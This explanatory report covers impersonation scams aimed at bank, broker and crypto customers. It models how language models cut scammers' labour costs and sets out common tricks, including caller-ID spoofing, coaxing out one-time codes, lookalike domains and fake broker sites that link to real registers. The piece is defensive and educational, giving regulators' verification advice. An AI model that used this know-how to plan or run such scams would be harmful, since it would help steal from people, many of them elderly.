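# Impersonation scams against customers of financial firms, and how language models change their cost

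## How these scams work and what they cost to run

In an impersonation scam, a criminal poses as a person or organization the victim has reason to trust. Customers of banks, brokers and crypto exchanges make good targets because they hold money that can leave an account within minutes and they half expect strangers to contact them about it. For most of these scams' history, the main expense was paying people to write the messages and hold the conversations. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of that work. How much difference this makes depends on what the rest of the scam costs.

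People in the US reported losing $3.5 billion in 2025 to imposter scams, a category that covers every kind of impersonation, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer-protection agency. That was nearly three times the 2020 figure. Criminals posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion of the total, with fake banks taking the most, and criminals posing as government took about $920 million. The agency received more than 1 million imposter reports that year, including some about fake toll bills, according to an FTC (2026) notice to consumers. Most of the reports involved no loss of money, according to *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026), a CNBC article.

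The FBI's total is larger because it covers every sort of internet crime. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for 2025. Of those complaints, 22,364 mention AI. Investment fraud accounts for $8.6 billion of the losses and government impersonation for $797.9 million. *New FBI Report* (2026), from AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, notes that the two agencies' figures overlap. Adding them together would therefore count some losses twice. Neither figure includes losses that victims didn't report.

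### Three roles and the stages they share

Some criminals pose as regulators so that their requests seem official. *Impersonation Schemes*, a warning from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes people who claim to work for the agency and ask about shareholdings, account numbers, PINs and passwords. Other criminals pose as registered representatives, the formal term for brokers licensed to sell securities for a US brokerage firm. They use a real broker's name, put up a web page with the logo of that broker's firm, and may even link to the firm's genuine site. They can also quote the correct registration number for the broker or firm (the CRD number in the US), because it is public.

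The third role is the firm's own security staff, who call or text about a suspicious payment. Criminals also combine roles. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes cases in which a fake bank employee tells the customer that someone has used their details to buy firearms, then passes the customer to an accomplice posing as a police officer.

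These scams go through much the same stages whatever role the criminal plays. The criminal has to find a target, and often does some research before making contact, because a caller who already knows where someone banks is easier to believe. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking trade body, describes criminals using information from data breaches and earlier scams to make an approach sound genuine.

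Scammers contact victims by text, phone, email or social media, and sometimes the victim makes first contact. The FBI describes criminals who buy search advertisements that imitate a bank's, so that a customer looking for the bank's sign-in page lands on a fake one.

Then the criminal has to establish authority. On the phone, they can use caller-ID spoofing, which makes a call display a number that the caller does not hold. The calling side supplies the number shown on the screen, and some phone services let a caller supply almost any number. If the criminal spoofs the bank's number and the victim has it saved, the phone may well show the bank's name. The FBI therefore advises people to distrust caller ID, hang up, find the right number and call it.

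After claiming authority, the scammer uses fear or hope to make the victim act. To frighten the victim, the scammer usually says that a fraud is in progress on the account. Recovery scams use hope, targeting people who have already been defrauded and offering to get their money back. Between December 2023 and February 2025, the FBI (2025) received more than 100 reports of criminals posing as staff of its own complaint centre. In almost all of them, the criminals claimed to have recovered the victim's money or offered to help recover it.

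The last two stages are taking the money, or the information needed to get it, and moving the proceeds out of reach. Criminals send the money through accounts they control, some of which belong to money mules, people who let others move stolen funds through their accounts. According to the FBI, many of the accounts that receive money from hijacked bank accounts are linked to cryptocurrency wallets, which makes the money hard to trace and recover.

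### Who makes the payment

Criminals take the money in two main ways. In an account takeover, the criminal signs in as the customer and moves it. A stolen password is often not enough, because many banks also send a one-time code, a short number that the customer types in to confirm a sign-in or a payment. The code is meant to show that whoever enters it has the customer's phone, but anyone who learns the code can use it. So the criminal enters the stolen password, the bank texts a code to the customer, and the caller posing as the "security team" asks the customer to read it out. According to the FBI, the criminal then resets the password, which locks the owner out, and wires the money away.

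In an authorised payment scam, the criminal deceives the customer into making the payment. Criminals who pose as security staff usually use the "safe account" version. They tell the customer that someone has broken into their account and that they must protect the balance by transferring it to a new account, which belongs to the criminal. The FTC says victims' losses from such fake alerts are often "limited only by their available funds".

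British banks count remote banking fraud separately from authorised payment scams, in which criminals trick customers into sending the money themselves. UK Finance recorded £104.4 million of remote banking fraud in 2025, where a criminal got into an account online, by phone or through an app and transferred money out. Authorised payment scams cost £576.4 million, mostly through fake investments and goods that never arrived. Criminals posing as police or bank staff accounted for £55.5 million of that, in 6,016 cases.

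The distinction matters because a stronger sign-in doesn't stop a customer who has signed in properly and wants to pay. But Open Banking (2026), a British payments body, relays reports from account providers that newer scams blur the distinction. For example, a customer might read out a code believing it cancels a payment when it actually approves one. The customer has then authorised something, but did not intend to authorise that payment.

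### A cost model

A scammer who contacts many people needs the few who pay to cover the cost of all the others. Let p be the share of contacts who pay (or whose accounts the criminal empties), L the average loss per victim, m the share of the money lost in laundering, and c the cost of one contact. Laundering here covers mules' fees, exchange costs and payments that a bank freezes in time. The expected profit per contact is then

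p × L × (1 − m) − c

The scammer breaks even when this equals zero. Moving c to the other side and dividing by L(1 − m) gives the break-even rate:

p* = c / (L(1 − m))

In an invented example, L is $1,000 and m is 0.3, so each victim brings in $700 after laundering. If a contact costs $2, the break-even rate is 2/700, or 0.29%, about one payer in 350 contacts. If a contact costs $0.40, the rate is 0.06%, or one in 1,750. If one contact in 1,000 pays, the scammer loses $1.30 per contact at the higher cost but earns $0.30 at the lower one, with the same story and equally wary victims.

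Losses vary widely from case to case, which a single L doesn't show. Dividing the losses in the FBI's 2025 figures by the number of complaints gives an average of about $24,600 for government impersonation and about $76,500 for account takeover. UK Finance's figures give roughly £9,200 per case for impersonation of police and bank staff. The American averages are probably high because people who have lost a lot have more reason to complain to the FBI. A few very large losses also raise such averages. Quartz (2026) reported that losses of $100,000 or more made up 68% of the total that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing in 2024.

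With L at $24,600 and c still at $2, one payer in about 8,600 contacts would be enough. A theft of that size probably takes hours of conversation, so $2 is too low, but it remains true that scams taking larger sums can succeed with a smaller share of contacts paying. The cost of the first call was never much of an obstacle to those scams. Cheaper contacts make the most difference to scams that take small sums, which the cost of human labour could easily make unprofitable.

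The model has no separate term for fixed costs, such as building a fake website, so they have to be averaged over all contacts and included in c. It also leaves out the risk of arrest.

### Why the old emails were so implausible

The best-known argument about labour in scams concerns the advance-fee scam, in which the victim pays a fee to release money that does not exist. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) started from an online catalogue of scam emails, of which 51% named Nigeria as the source of the funds and another 34% named some other West African country. This was odd because scammers who were already lying about the money could have lied about the country too, and Nigeria was by then so closely associated with scams that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" when someone typed "Nigeria".

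Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, noted that sending the first email costs almost nothing and that the labour starts when people reply, because someone then has to write back to each of them, perhaps for weeks. Anyone who replies but later grows suspicious and drops out has taken up that labour without paying. Herley calls these people false positives, like healthy patients flagged by a medical test. The absurd email reduces their number because nearly everyone who would have backed out later deletes it at once. Those who still answer are unusually likely to pay.

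Herley supposes that a fraction d of the population would pay if approached, each yielding a net gain G, and that each attempt costs C. Approaching everybody is profitable only if d > C/(G + C). Since G is the gain after subtracting the cost of the attempt, G + C equals L(1 − m) in the cost model above, and the threshold is the same p*. If one person in a hundred would pay, the net gain from a success must exceed 99 times the cost of an attempt.

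Another example with invented figures shows how the filter works by comparing two emails sent to the same list. L stays at $1,000 and m at 0.3, and a contact is counted from the first reply.

| Email (invented figures) | Replies | Victims who pay | Income after laundering | Profit at $20 per reply | Profit at $0.40 per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | $7,000 | −$13,000 | $6,600 |
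| Far-fetched | 100 | 6 | $4,200 | $2,200 | $4,160 |

At $20 of labour per reply, only the far-fetched email is worth sending, even though it finds fewer victims. At $0.40, both emails make money, and the plausible one makes more. If Herley is right about why the old emails were so far-fetched, cheaper replies remove the reason to write them that way.

The cost of an attempt also affects how many people a scammer chooses to approach. Herley imagines a scammer who ranks people by how promising they look, and who places someone who would pay above someone who wouldn't 90% of the time. A success brings in nine times the cost of an attempt. If one person in ten would pay, the most profitable plan reaches 81.8% of those who would pay. If only one in a hundred would pay, it reaches 34% of them, because finding the rest would cost too much. The number of victims therefore falls almost 24-fold, although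 the number of people who would pay falls only tenfold. By the same formula, if an attempt cost about eleven times less and the gain stayed the same, the most profitable plan would again reach 81.8% of this smaller group.

Cheaper attempts also make a scammer less likely to run out of money before finding a victim. In another of Herley's examples, an attempt costs $20, one in 1,000 succeeds, and a scammer who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all without finding a victim. At $0.40 an attempt, the same $10,000 buys 25,000 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is practically zero.

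Herley's explanation is theoretical. He had no scammers' accounts to examine, and he guesses that perhaps one in 10,000 people, or fewer, would fall for the email. The explanation fits the emails well, but habit and copying might explain some of them too. It applies only partly to the scams described here. A message from a "bank" has to look ordinary to work, so the criminal cannot use absurdity to find likely payers and needs another way, such as a stolen customer list.

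Herley's remedy was to add more false positives by having decoys waste scammers' time. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) tested the idea in a simulation with automated decoys. The scammer's earnings fell steadily as decoys multiplied, but turned negative only once decoys made up more than 55% of the targets. Decoys also hurt a scammer less when a language model handles the conversations, because they waste less of the scammer's own time.

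### What a language model changes and what it leaves alone

Labour is the clearest example of a cost that language models can change. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that criminals have forced hundreds of thousands of trafficked workers to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Squire had language models play both sides of a small advance-fee scam and spent about 2.5 cents for each simulated payment. Because the simulated victims were programs, the rate at which they paid is weak evidence of how often human victims would pay. The cost of generating the conversations is realistic enough, though a phone call would add charges for speech and for the line.

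Language skill used to limit who could run these scams. Herley notes that writing the Nigerian emails required command of a language foreign to most Nigerians. A language model can write fluent English, German or Japanese for anyone, so the same crew can target more countries. It may also raise p where clumsy grammar used to put people off.

Tailoring messages to each target has also become cheap. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of emails built from people's public social media posts, puts the cost of generating each email at $0.002 to $0.004. A person who read the posts before writing would need several minutes per target. A call centre also pays its staff while they wait, whereas a model costs almost nothing between messages and can reply at any hour.

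The scammer still needs an account to receive the money. Herley pointed out that criminals steal passwords by the million but still have to recruit and manage mules to empty the accounts. UK Finance's data show 12,438 mules disrupted in 2025. In the cost model, m is the share of the money the scammer loses at this stage, and it can matter as much as c. To cancel out the fall in c from $2 to $0.40 in the invented example, m would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.86, so that the scammer kept $140 of each $1,000 instead of $700. That is a steep rise, but banks push m up when they freeze payments quickly.

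Phone lines and online accounts also remain a cost, because carriers and platforms can shut them down and the criminal then has to replace them. Squire notes that the experiment left out a genuine marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation, and a way to move the money. Stolen customer data remains a cost too. A model can write a convincing message about someone's brokerage account, but the criminal still has to learn that the account exists.

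British figures give some reason not to rely too heavily on c alone. Cases of criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025, and losses fell from £137.3 million to £55.5 million, while language models became cheap and common. UK Finance thinks the likely cause is publicity and warnings during the payment process, which in the model means a lower p. Criminals do not seem to have stopped trying. BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, saw a 62% rise in scam attempts of all kinds at nine British financial institutions in 2025. Losses to investment scams rose by 40% that year, so some of the criminals may have switched to those because they still worked.

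## Callers who claim to be the financial regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses and supervises financial firms in Britain. It rarely phones members of the public. Criminals who impersonate it by phone often begin with good news. In one of the most common versions, according to the FCA (2025), the caller says the regulator has recovered money from a crypto wallet that someone opened illegally in the victim's name, which would explain why the victim has never heard of the wallet. In another, the caller offers to help the victim recover money lost in a loan scam.

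The caller then asks for bank details or a payment. The caller can use bank details and passwords to take over the victim's account. A request for payment makes the call an advance-fee scam, and also a recovery scam if the victim has already lost money to fraud.

The FCA describes scam emails telling people that their creditors have won a county court judgment (a court order to pay a debt) against them, and that they must pay the FCA what they owe.

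Inquisitr's *Nottinghamshire Police warns of WhatsApp scams using FCA and bank logos* (2026) describes WhatsApp video calls in which the caller displays the logo of the FCA or a bank. Some callers have persuaded victims to share their screens, which can expose the victims' online banking. In some cases an Uber driver then collected the victim's bank card and PIN, and someone used the card in shops. It is unclear whether the drivers knew what they were carrying.

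### What the British figures count

The FCA's helpline received 4,465 reports of these scams in the first half of 2025, and 480 people had sent money. Almost two-thirds of the reports came from people aged 56 or over. Criminals may be targeting older people, but older people may also be more likely to answer the phone or report a suspicious call.

The 480 people who paid account for 10.8% of the 4,465 reports to the FCA. The success rate per call is unknown because nobody knows how many calls the criminals made. Most people who hang up on a scammer probably never tell the regulator, and some who pay don't report it either, out of shame or because they still believe the caller.

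Estimates of the true rate depend heavily on who reports. Suppose, for illustration, that half of those who paid told the FCA, and so did one in 100 of those who didn't pay. The criminals would then have reached about 399,000 people, of whom 960 paid, a rate of 0.24%. If one in ten of those who didn't pay had reported, the rate would be 2.4%. The same published figures could therefore give tenfold different values for p, the share of contacts who pay in the cost model.

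The trend is also hard to determine. PYMNTS's *FCA Cautions Against Rise of Impersonation Scams* (2025) gives figures for the first half of each of three years. Subtracting the figures for the first half of 2024 from the FCA's full-year totals gives figures for the second half of that year.

| Period | Reports | People who paid | Payers per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 6,274 | 275 | 4.4 |
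| January–June 2024 | 5,505 | 460 | 8.4 |
| July–December 2024 | 4,874 | 531 | 10.9 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,465 | 480 | 10.8 |

Reports fell by 29% between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, while the number of people who paid rose by 75%. People may have stopped reporting obvious fakes, but that would explain only the fall in reports. The rise in payers may mean that criminals became more convincing or made more calls, or that victims became more willing to come forward. Most of the rise had happened by early 2024, and fewer people paid in the latest half-year than in the one before.

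More recent evidence is patchier. In June 2026, Kenning reported the FCA's third alert in three months about scammers impersonating it (*Fraud website latest addition to growing list of FCA fakes*). Nottinghamshire Police described a sharp rise in reports that November. Neither source gives a national count, so it is hard to say whether more people are paying.

### The American version

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. Criminals have used its name for almost as long as it has existed. An early FINRA warning, from 2007, describes calls to people in the UK who owned nearly worthless American shares. The callers posed as a real brokerage firm and offered to buy the shares back if the investor first paid an administrative fee.

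To reassure the investor, the criminals sent an email from "FINRA Shareholder Support", a department that doesn't exist. They attached the real firm's report from BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database of brokers, after removing the firm's phone number. An investor could read an accurate description of a licensed firm and still depend on the scammer to contact it.

According to FINRA's *Imposter Scams* (2018), some of the criminals found people to call by using shareholder lists from defunct companies, or other lists of people's names, phone numbers and holdings. Someone who owns worthless shares has already lost money and may well want to believe that a buyer has turned up.

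Some of these scams took a lot of work. A British investor showed FINRA a letter that appeared to come from its head of enforcement and asked for $28,000 in advance. The attachments ran to more than 60 pages and included fake trade reports and government forms, according to FINRA (2018). In another case, the scammers promised more than $4 million, supposedly held in an American bank.

The newer version of this scam still involves fees but uses more convincing fakes. FINRA's *Protecting Yourself From Regulator Imposter Scams* (2026) describes realistic staff badges, fake seals and documents with "signatures" from regulators that don't exist. It also says that some criminals pose as FINRA executives in live calls, using cloned voices and deepfake video, which is synthetic video of a real person. Others write from lookalike email domains, such as one that ends in ".eu" instead of ".org".

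Another variant targets firms. By 26 March 2026, brokerage firms were receiving emails in FINRA's name about a "time-sensitive matter", with the recipient firm's name in the subject line. The sender wanted the recipient to reply and set up a Microsoft Teams call, according to FINRA's *Cyber Alert* (2026). FINRA said similar campaigns were targeting other firms regulated by the SEC, as well as the New York Department of Financial Services.

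The sender's address contained "finra.org", but more text came after it. Whoever owns the last part of a domain name can put anything they like in front of it, so the criminals could place "finra.org" at the start of a domain they controlled. Someone reading quickly, or on a phone that cuts off long addresses, may see only the genuine part.

FINRA doesn't say what happened on the Teams calls, but it warns that links and attachments from such senders can steal sign-in details. An employee's sign-in could be more useful to a scammer than a customer's, because it might give access to a list of customers and their accounts.

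British firms receive similar messages. The FCA's *Alert for firms* describes letters from March and April 2026 that use the name of the FCA's deputy chief executive and give a fake FCA phone number. It also describes texts that appear to come from the sender of the FCA's real one-time codes. The texts warn of a data breach and give a number to call, and whoever answers may ask for bank details. People who distrust incoming calls may feel safer making the call themselves.

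### Why a regulator makes a good disguise

Most people have some idea of how their bank contacts them, but few have ever dealt with a financial regulator, so they have nothing to compare a scammer's call with. They may not know whether the FCA phones people, holds recovered money or charges for returning it.

Scammers also exploit people's fear of penalties and the authority they associate with official institutions, according to GovExec's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026). Even people who know their regulator well can fall for this. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes callers who tell medical practitioners that their licence is expiring, or that someone has used it in a crime. This scam led to 3,322 complaints and more than $37 million in losses between January 2025 and July 2026.

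A caller posing as a regulator can plausibly ask for secrecy, since real investigations are often confidential. The FBI says scammers urge victims not to tell their families or banks, and keep them on the phone throughout. This cuts victims off from anyone who might recognise the scam. Requests for fees also sound natural from an official body, because people are used to paying governments for passports, licences and court cases.

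Posing as the regulator works especially well on people who have already lost money. Someone who has reported a fraud may be hoping for a call from the authorities. The FCA (2021), in guidance updated in January 2026, says it does on rare occasions phone people it thinks have been victims of financial crime, and may ask them for personal details.

Criminals don't have to search for earlier victims. According to the FCA's *Recovery room scams* (2019), the gang behind the first scam may call again under another name or sell the victim's details to other gangs. Like the far-fetched emails Herley describes, a list of earlier victims helps criminals find people who are likely to pay. It also shows how much each person lost and how.

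Criminals can also collect a new list of victims through fake complaint websites. In July 2026 the FBI warned of AI-generated videos of its senior officials that send viewers to fake copies of its complaint website, according to SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026). Victims who file a report there give the scammers the details of their case.

### How much Americans report losing

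American figures cover every kind of government impersonation, so only some of the cases involve a financial regulator. The FBI received 32,424 complaints in 2025, up from 17,367 in 2024, and losses rose from $406 million to $798 million (MeriTalk, 2026). FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* (2026) reports about 14,200 complaints in 2023.

The average loss rose only slightly, from about $23,400 to $24,600, so almost all of the increase in total losses came from the number of complaints. This is consistent with criminals reaching more people, but it could also mean that a larger share of people believed them, or that a larger share of victims complained.

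The rise seems to have continued. From January 2025 to July 2026, the FBI counted nearly 61,000 complaints and more than $1.6 billion in losses. If it used the same definition as in its annual report, about 28,600 of those complaints came in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 4,100 a month, compared with 2,700 a month in 2025.

Older people lose the most here too. In the FBI's 2025 figures, people aged 60 or over made 27% of the government-impersonation complaints but accounted for 52% of the losses.

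Recovery scams led to 10,516 complaints and $1.4 billion in losses in 2025, or about $133,000 per complaint. The FBI warns that these losses may include what the victim lost in the earlier scam, which probably explains the high average. The same complaints presumably appear under other headings, including government impersonation, because recovery scams are not one of the FBI's main crime types. The $1.4 billion therefore can't be added to the $798 million.

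Victims mentioned AI in only 260 (0.8%) of the government-impersonation complaints, compared with 2.2% of all complaints to the FBI. Losses in those 260 cases came to $7.1 million. These figures depend on what victims noticed and thought worth mentioning. They may notice a strange voice or a glitch on a video call, but a letter drafted by a language model looks like any other letter. Some victims may also suspect AI where there was none.

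British figures have the same problem. Investment-fraud reports mentioning suspected AI rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, according to Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*. Criminals may have used AI more, but people have also become readier to suspect it. In an FCA survey (2026), a third of British adults said they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI.

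### What a language model could supply

Regulators have mostly reported AI-generated sound and images in these scams, including the cloned voices and deepfakes described by FINRA, the fake officials on video calls described by the FBI, and videos that lead to false complaint sites. A caller with a cloned voice still needs a script, but these warnings don't mention language models writing scripts or holding conversations. The closest evidence comes from investment scams, where the FBI says criminals often use AI to produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim.

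A language model would probably help impersonators with correspondence. FINRA says that the messages have become more sophisticated but does not say why. The FCA still lists spelling mistakes and poor grammar among the signs of a fake, but their absence is now only weak evidence that a message is genuine, because a model can write it.

The 60 pages sent to the British investor in 2018 show that criminals could forge long documents before modern language models existed. A model could draft most of that text in minutes and change the names, sums and dates for the next investor. The seals, badges and signatures would need image tools, or someone to copy and paste them.

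Language models may save scammers the most money on patient follow-up, because they can now keep up the conversation with the victim. In 2018, FINRA described a "courtship" during which the fraudster was always available to talk, and thought investors might find this refreshing in an age of automated assistants.

As with other cheap contacts, the saving matters most when the sums are small. Suppose each attempt to win over an investor takes 50 hours of work at $10 an hour, or $500, and laundering takes 30% of the proceeds. A fee of $28,000 leaves $19,600, so the scam breaks even if one investor in 39 pays. A fee of $500 leaves $350, so the scam loses money even if every investor pays. Cheaper conversation may therefore lead scammers to spend as much time persuading people with less money, although no regulator has reported seeing this.

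Scammers are also likely to use language models to work in other languages. FINRA said in 2018 that most of the schemes it saw targeted people abroad, particularly in the UK and Australia. That may be because both countries speak English, though both also have many private shareholders. In the US, some criminals already pose as foreign police or diplomats to threaten immigrants and international students, at times with fake uniforms and mock government offices. The FBI received 1,809 complaints about this between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $140 million. Gangs could use a model to do this in more languages, but the FBI doesn't say that any has.

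### Testing the regulators' advice

The authorities publish rules about what they will and won't do, and most also give a way to check.

| Authority | What it says it never does | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | Ask people to transfer money to it, ask for PINs or passwords, use WhatsApp, or make automated calls | Ring its published helpline |
| FINRA | Ask investors for money, guarantee an investment, or request access to someone's assets | Use contact details found independently |
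| FBI complaint centre | Contact people directly for information or money | Use official, public contact details |

The SEC has a phone line through which people can reach a named member of staff and ask whether a message is genuine.

These rules are clear enough to someone reading them calmly, but they are harder to follow for a victim who already expects to pay. In an invented example, a woman lost £8,000 to a fake investment and reported it. Last week, a caller claiming to be from the FCA told her that the money was safe and that she would have to pay £400 in tax before it was released. The caller rings again today to collect the tax.

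Several of the usual warnings don't help her. She is supposed to be wary of unexpected contact, but she has been expecting this call. The FCA says scammers can spoof its switchboard number, so her screen may show the real one. She knows not to give out her PIN, but the caller hasn't asked for it.

Asking a caller for identification may make things worse. The FBI advises people to ask for credentials and then verify them through official channels, but a victim who asks without verifying may receive one of the realistic badges that FINRA describes. The FCA has a more useful rule. Its staff never share photo ID to prove who they are, so a caller who sends some is an impostor.

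The FCA also suggests asking anyone who offers to recover losses how they know about the losses. Only law enforcement agencies can share fraud reports, and they can't share them with private recovery companies, so the question can expose a caller who claims to work for one. It is much less effective against someone posing as the authorities, because the real authorities could plausibly have seen the report.

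The rule against transfers comes closer, but she could read it too narrowly. The FCA says it would never ask people to transfer money "to us", and the caller may describe the £400 as a tax or a solicitor's bill, payable to somebody else. The FCA gave a broader rule in a warning about people targeted after dealing with an unauthorised firm called BubbleXT, saying it "would never propose that consumers should make payments to recover lost funds". That rule applies whatever the fee is called and whoever receives it.

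The same rule applies to emails claiming that the FCA sponsors someone else's recovery scheme. According to the FCA, former customers of another firm, Finteractive, received such emails along with demands for upfront payments, often in crypto. A private company is harder to judge by the fee alone, since some legitimate firms charge to pursue claims. In Britain they need FCA authorisation to do so, which a customer can check.

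Still, the woman has to know the broader rule and believe it over a caller who has been patient and kind to her for a week. A call-back check is easier because she only has to end the call, find the FCA's number herself and ask whether the £400 is real.

Calling the FCA to verify a caller can fail if customers take the number from the caller or from a copied website. The FCA says cloned versions of its site can be very convincing, and the address of one imitation of its register differed from the real one only by a hyphen in place of a dot. The check also fails if the caller persuades customers to stay on the line or keep the matter secret. The regulator says real FCA staff won't mind waiting while customers check.

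## Websites that copy a real broker's identity

Anyone can look up an American broker in FINRA's BrokerCheck database and see where the broker has worked and which exams they have passed. Criminals can copy these details onto a website in the broker's name. An investor who compares the site with BrokerCheck then finds that almost everything on it is true, except the phone number and email address.

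In December 2024, the SEC filed *SEC v. Onyeachonam, Asiegbu and Nweke-Eze* against three men living in Nigeria. In its notice of the lawsuit, *Chibuzo Augustine Onyeachonam, Stanley Chidubem Asiegbu, and Chukwuebuka Martin Newke-Eze* (2024), the SEC alleges that they stole more than $2.9 million from at least 28 investors, an average of about $104,000 each. *Three Nigerian Men Indicted In Multi-Million Dollar Internet-Enabled Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, reports that federal prosecutors charged the same men with wire fraud, securities fraud and identity theft. The prosecutors put the total at about $3 million and date the start of the scheme to around 2018.

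### From a YouTube comment to a withdrawal fee

The men allegedly impersonated at least 22 brokers and investment advisers at prominent American firms, according to WealthManagement's *SEC: Fraudsters Used Fake Websites, Voice Software to Impersonate Reps* (2024). They registered domain names that combined a broker's first and last names, like "johndoe.com", as Nicholson explains in *SEC Charges Trio With Impersonating Advisers in Fraud Targeting Retail Investors*. They also formed limited liability companies in the brokers' names, so that each broker seemed to run a firm. They took the career histories and credentials on the sites from BrokerCheck and the SEC's similar database of investment advisers.

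To bring people to the sites, the men posed as customers and praised the brokers in comments under investment videos on YouTube. They also used fake LinkedIn profiles and joined investment group chats, where they encouraged people to research the broker, according to *Beware of Fraudsters Impersonating Investment Professionals and Firms*, an alert from the SEC and the FBI. Investors then phoned or emailed the "broker" themselves, so the usual advice to distrust unexpected calls would not have helped them. Most of the brokers they impersonated were women, and the men used voice-changing software on the phone.

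The fake brokers promised returns of up to 25% a month. At that rate, $10,000 would grow to about $145,500 in a year.

The criminals told investors to open accounts at a genuine brokerage firm and a genuine crypto platform, and to put 80% or 90% of their money into crypto. The investors bought bitcoin and sent it to an address that supposedly funded their investments but belonged to the criminals. WealthManagement reports that the criminals mostly left the money in the brokerage accounts alone. That money may have made the arrangement more believable, because investors could see it was safe at a firm they knew.

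Investors also handed over their sign-in details, supposedly so that a program could copy the broker's trades into their accounts. Prosecutors say the criminals sometimes stole directly from investors' accounts at a crypto exchange. The scheme therefore included account takeovers as well as authorised payment scams.

The criminals directed investors to platforms they had created, with names such as LumenTrades, where account pages showed large, fictitious gains. Many investors sent more money after seeing these gains. Those who tried to withdraw had to pay fees or taxes first, as in other advance-fee scams, and prosecutors say the criminals still didn't release the funds. By then, according to the SEC, the bitcoin had passed through several addresses.

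These are still allegations. The three men were at large when prosecutors charged them, according to Morristown Minute's *Three Nigerian Nationals Indicted in $3 Million Internet Investment Fraud Scheme*, and there seems to have been no public announcement of an arrest or a judgment since. The SEC can win without the defendants appearing, because a court can give a default judgment when they don't respond. The SEC obtained one in June 2026 against the people and companies behind an allegedly fake crypto platform, 21 months after suing them, according to its *NanoBit Limited, et al* (2026). A default judgment may be of little use to victims if nobody can find the defendants or the bitcoin.

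### How criminals fabricate credentials

Most fabricated credentials combine something real with something false. The table uses examples from FINRA's *Be Alert to Signs of Imposter Investment Scams* (2026).

| What the investor sees | What is genuine | What can give it away |
|---|---|---|
| A registration number on a company's website | The number and the broker it belongs to | The company is not registered as a brokerage firm |
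| A BrokerCheck report that arrives as a file | The broker's name, number and career | It differs from the report the investor finds in BrokerCheck |
| A certificate from the SEC or FINRA | Nothing | US securities regulators don't issue certificates to firms or brokers |
| A trading app | The firm's name and logo | The developer has a different name, or the app's name has an extra word such as "Pro" or "Global" |

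The certificate is the easiest of these to judge, because an investor who knows the rule doesn't have to examine the document. The registration number is harder to judge because it belongs to a real broker, so a search for the number alone will return a genuine entry. The investor also has to look up the company or notice that the broker's entry names a different employer.

Fraudulent apps can be convincing because some are available in legitimate app stores. Criminals also pay press-release services to publish announcements about the apps, and the announcements then appear on financial news sites and look like journalism. FINRA suggests checking whether an app has changed its name repeatedly or has only a few reviews, nearly all of them perfect.

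Some sites use a regulator's name to collect identity documents. American Banker's *West African bad actor impersonates financial advisors to steal millions* describes fake broker sites that claimed FINRA carried out their identity checks, a service FINRA doesn't provide. The sites sent customers to a form for uploading a driving licence or a utility bill. DomainTools, the security company that investigated the sites, thought the criminals could use the documents themselves or sell them. It traced at least $1 million in stolen crypto to the group, in amounts such as $50,000 or $100,000.

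### What a public register can't show

A BrokerCheck entry shows that a licensed person with a certain name and registration number exists, but not that this person controls a particular website, phone number or WhatsApp account. An investor therefore can't tell from the entry whether the person on the phone is the broker.

Checking the register is still worthwhile, but it helps less when criminals use real brokers' names. Suppose 100 people offer investments through online comments. Ten are genuine brokers, 60 are criminals using made-up names, and 30 are criminals using real brokers' names. An investor who looks up all 100 can rule out the 60 with made-up names, but 30 of the remaining 40 are criminals. The check has reduced the share of criminals from 90% to 75%, which is still far too high to risk sending anyone money. If all 90 criminals used real brokers' names, the check would not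 rule out any of them.

Criminals therefore have good reason to encourage investors to check the broker's record. In the New Jersey case, some of the sites linked to the real broker's entry in BrokerCheck, FINRA's register. An investor who followed the link would reach a genuine FINRA page confirming the career history on the fake site, and would probably trust the site more. Criminals often choose brokers with long experience and no disciplinary record, according to FINRA, so the entry is also likely to reassure investors. BrokerCheck warns users that scam sites may link to it, American Banker notes, but an investor looking for the broker's record could easily skip the warning.

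The public record can also be false. In August 2026 the SEC sued 38 supposed investment advisers over the forms they had filed with it (*False Forms ADV Filings*, 2026). They had filed as exempt reporting advisers, which have lighter reporting duties and typically manage only private funds. The SEC alleges that they listed offices in Colorado where they had no presence and phone numbers that were disconnected or belonged to unrelated businesses. One was called LinkedIn Research Institute Ltd. Websites promoted some of them with fake certificates of SEC registration.

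The SEC has removed those filings, but false ones can stay up for a long time. An earlier case, SEC's *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd* (2026), concerned a form from July 2024. The SEC sued 16 months later and won a default judgment in June 2026. In the meantime, an individual investor's best protection is knowing that exempt reporting advisers do not normally seek customers like them.

### Reaching the real broker through Form CRS

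An investor can work around the register's weakness by contacting the broker through a channel the criminal doesn't control. US firms that serve ordinary investors publish a short document called a Client Relationship Summary, or Form CRS, which gives their contact details. The SEC explains that investors can find a genuine copy on Investor.gov, its site for individual investors, by choosing "Firm" in the search box, entering the firm's name, opening its details and selecting the relationship summary. The investor can then call the number in the document and ask for the broker by name.

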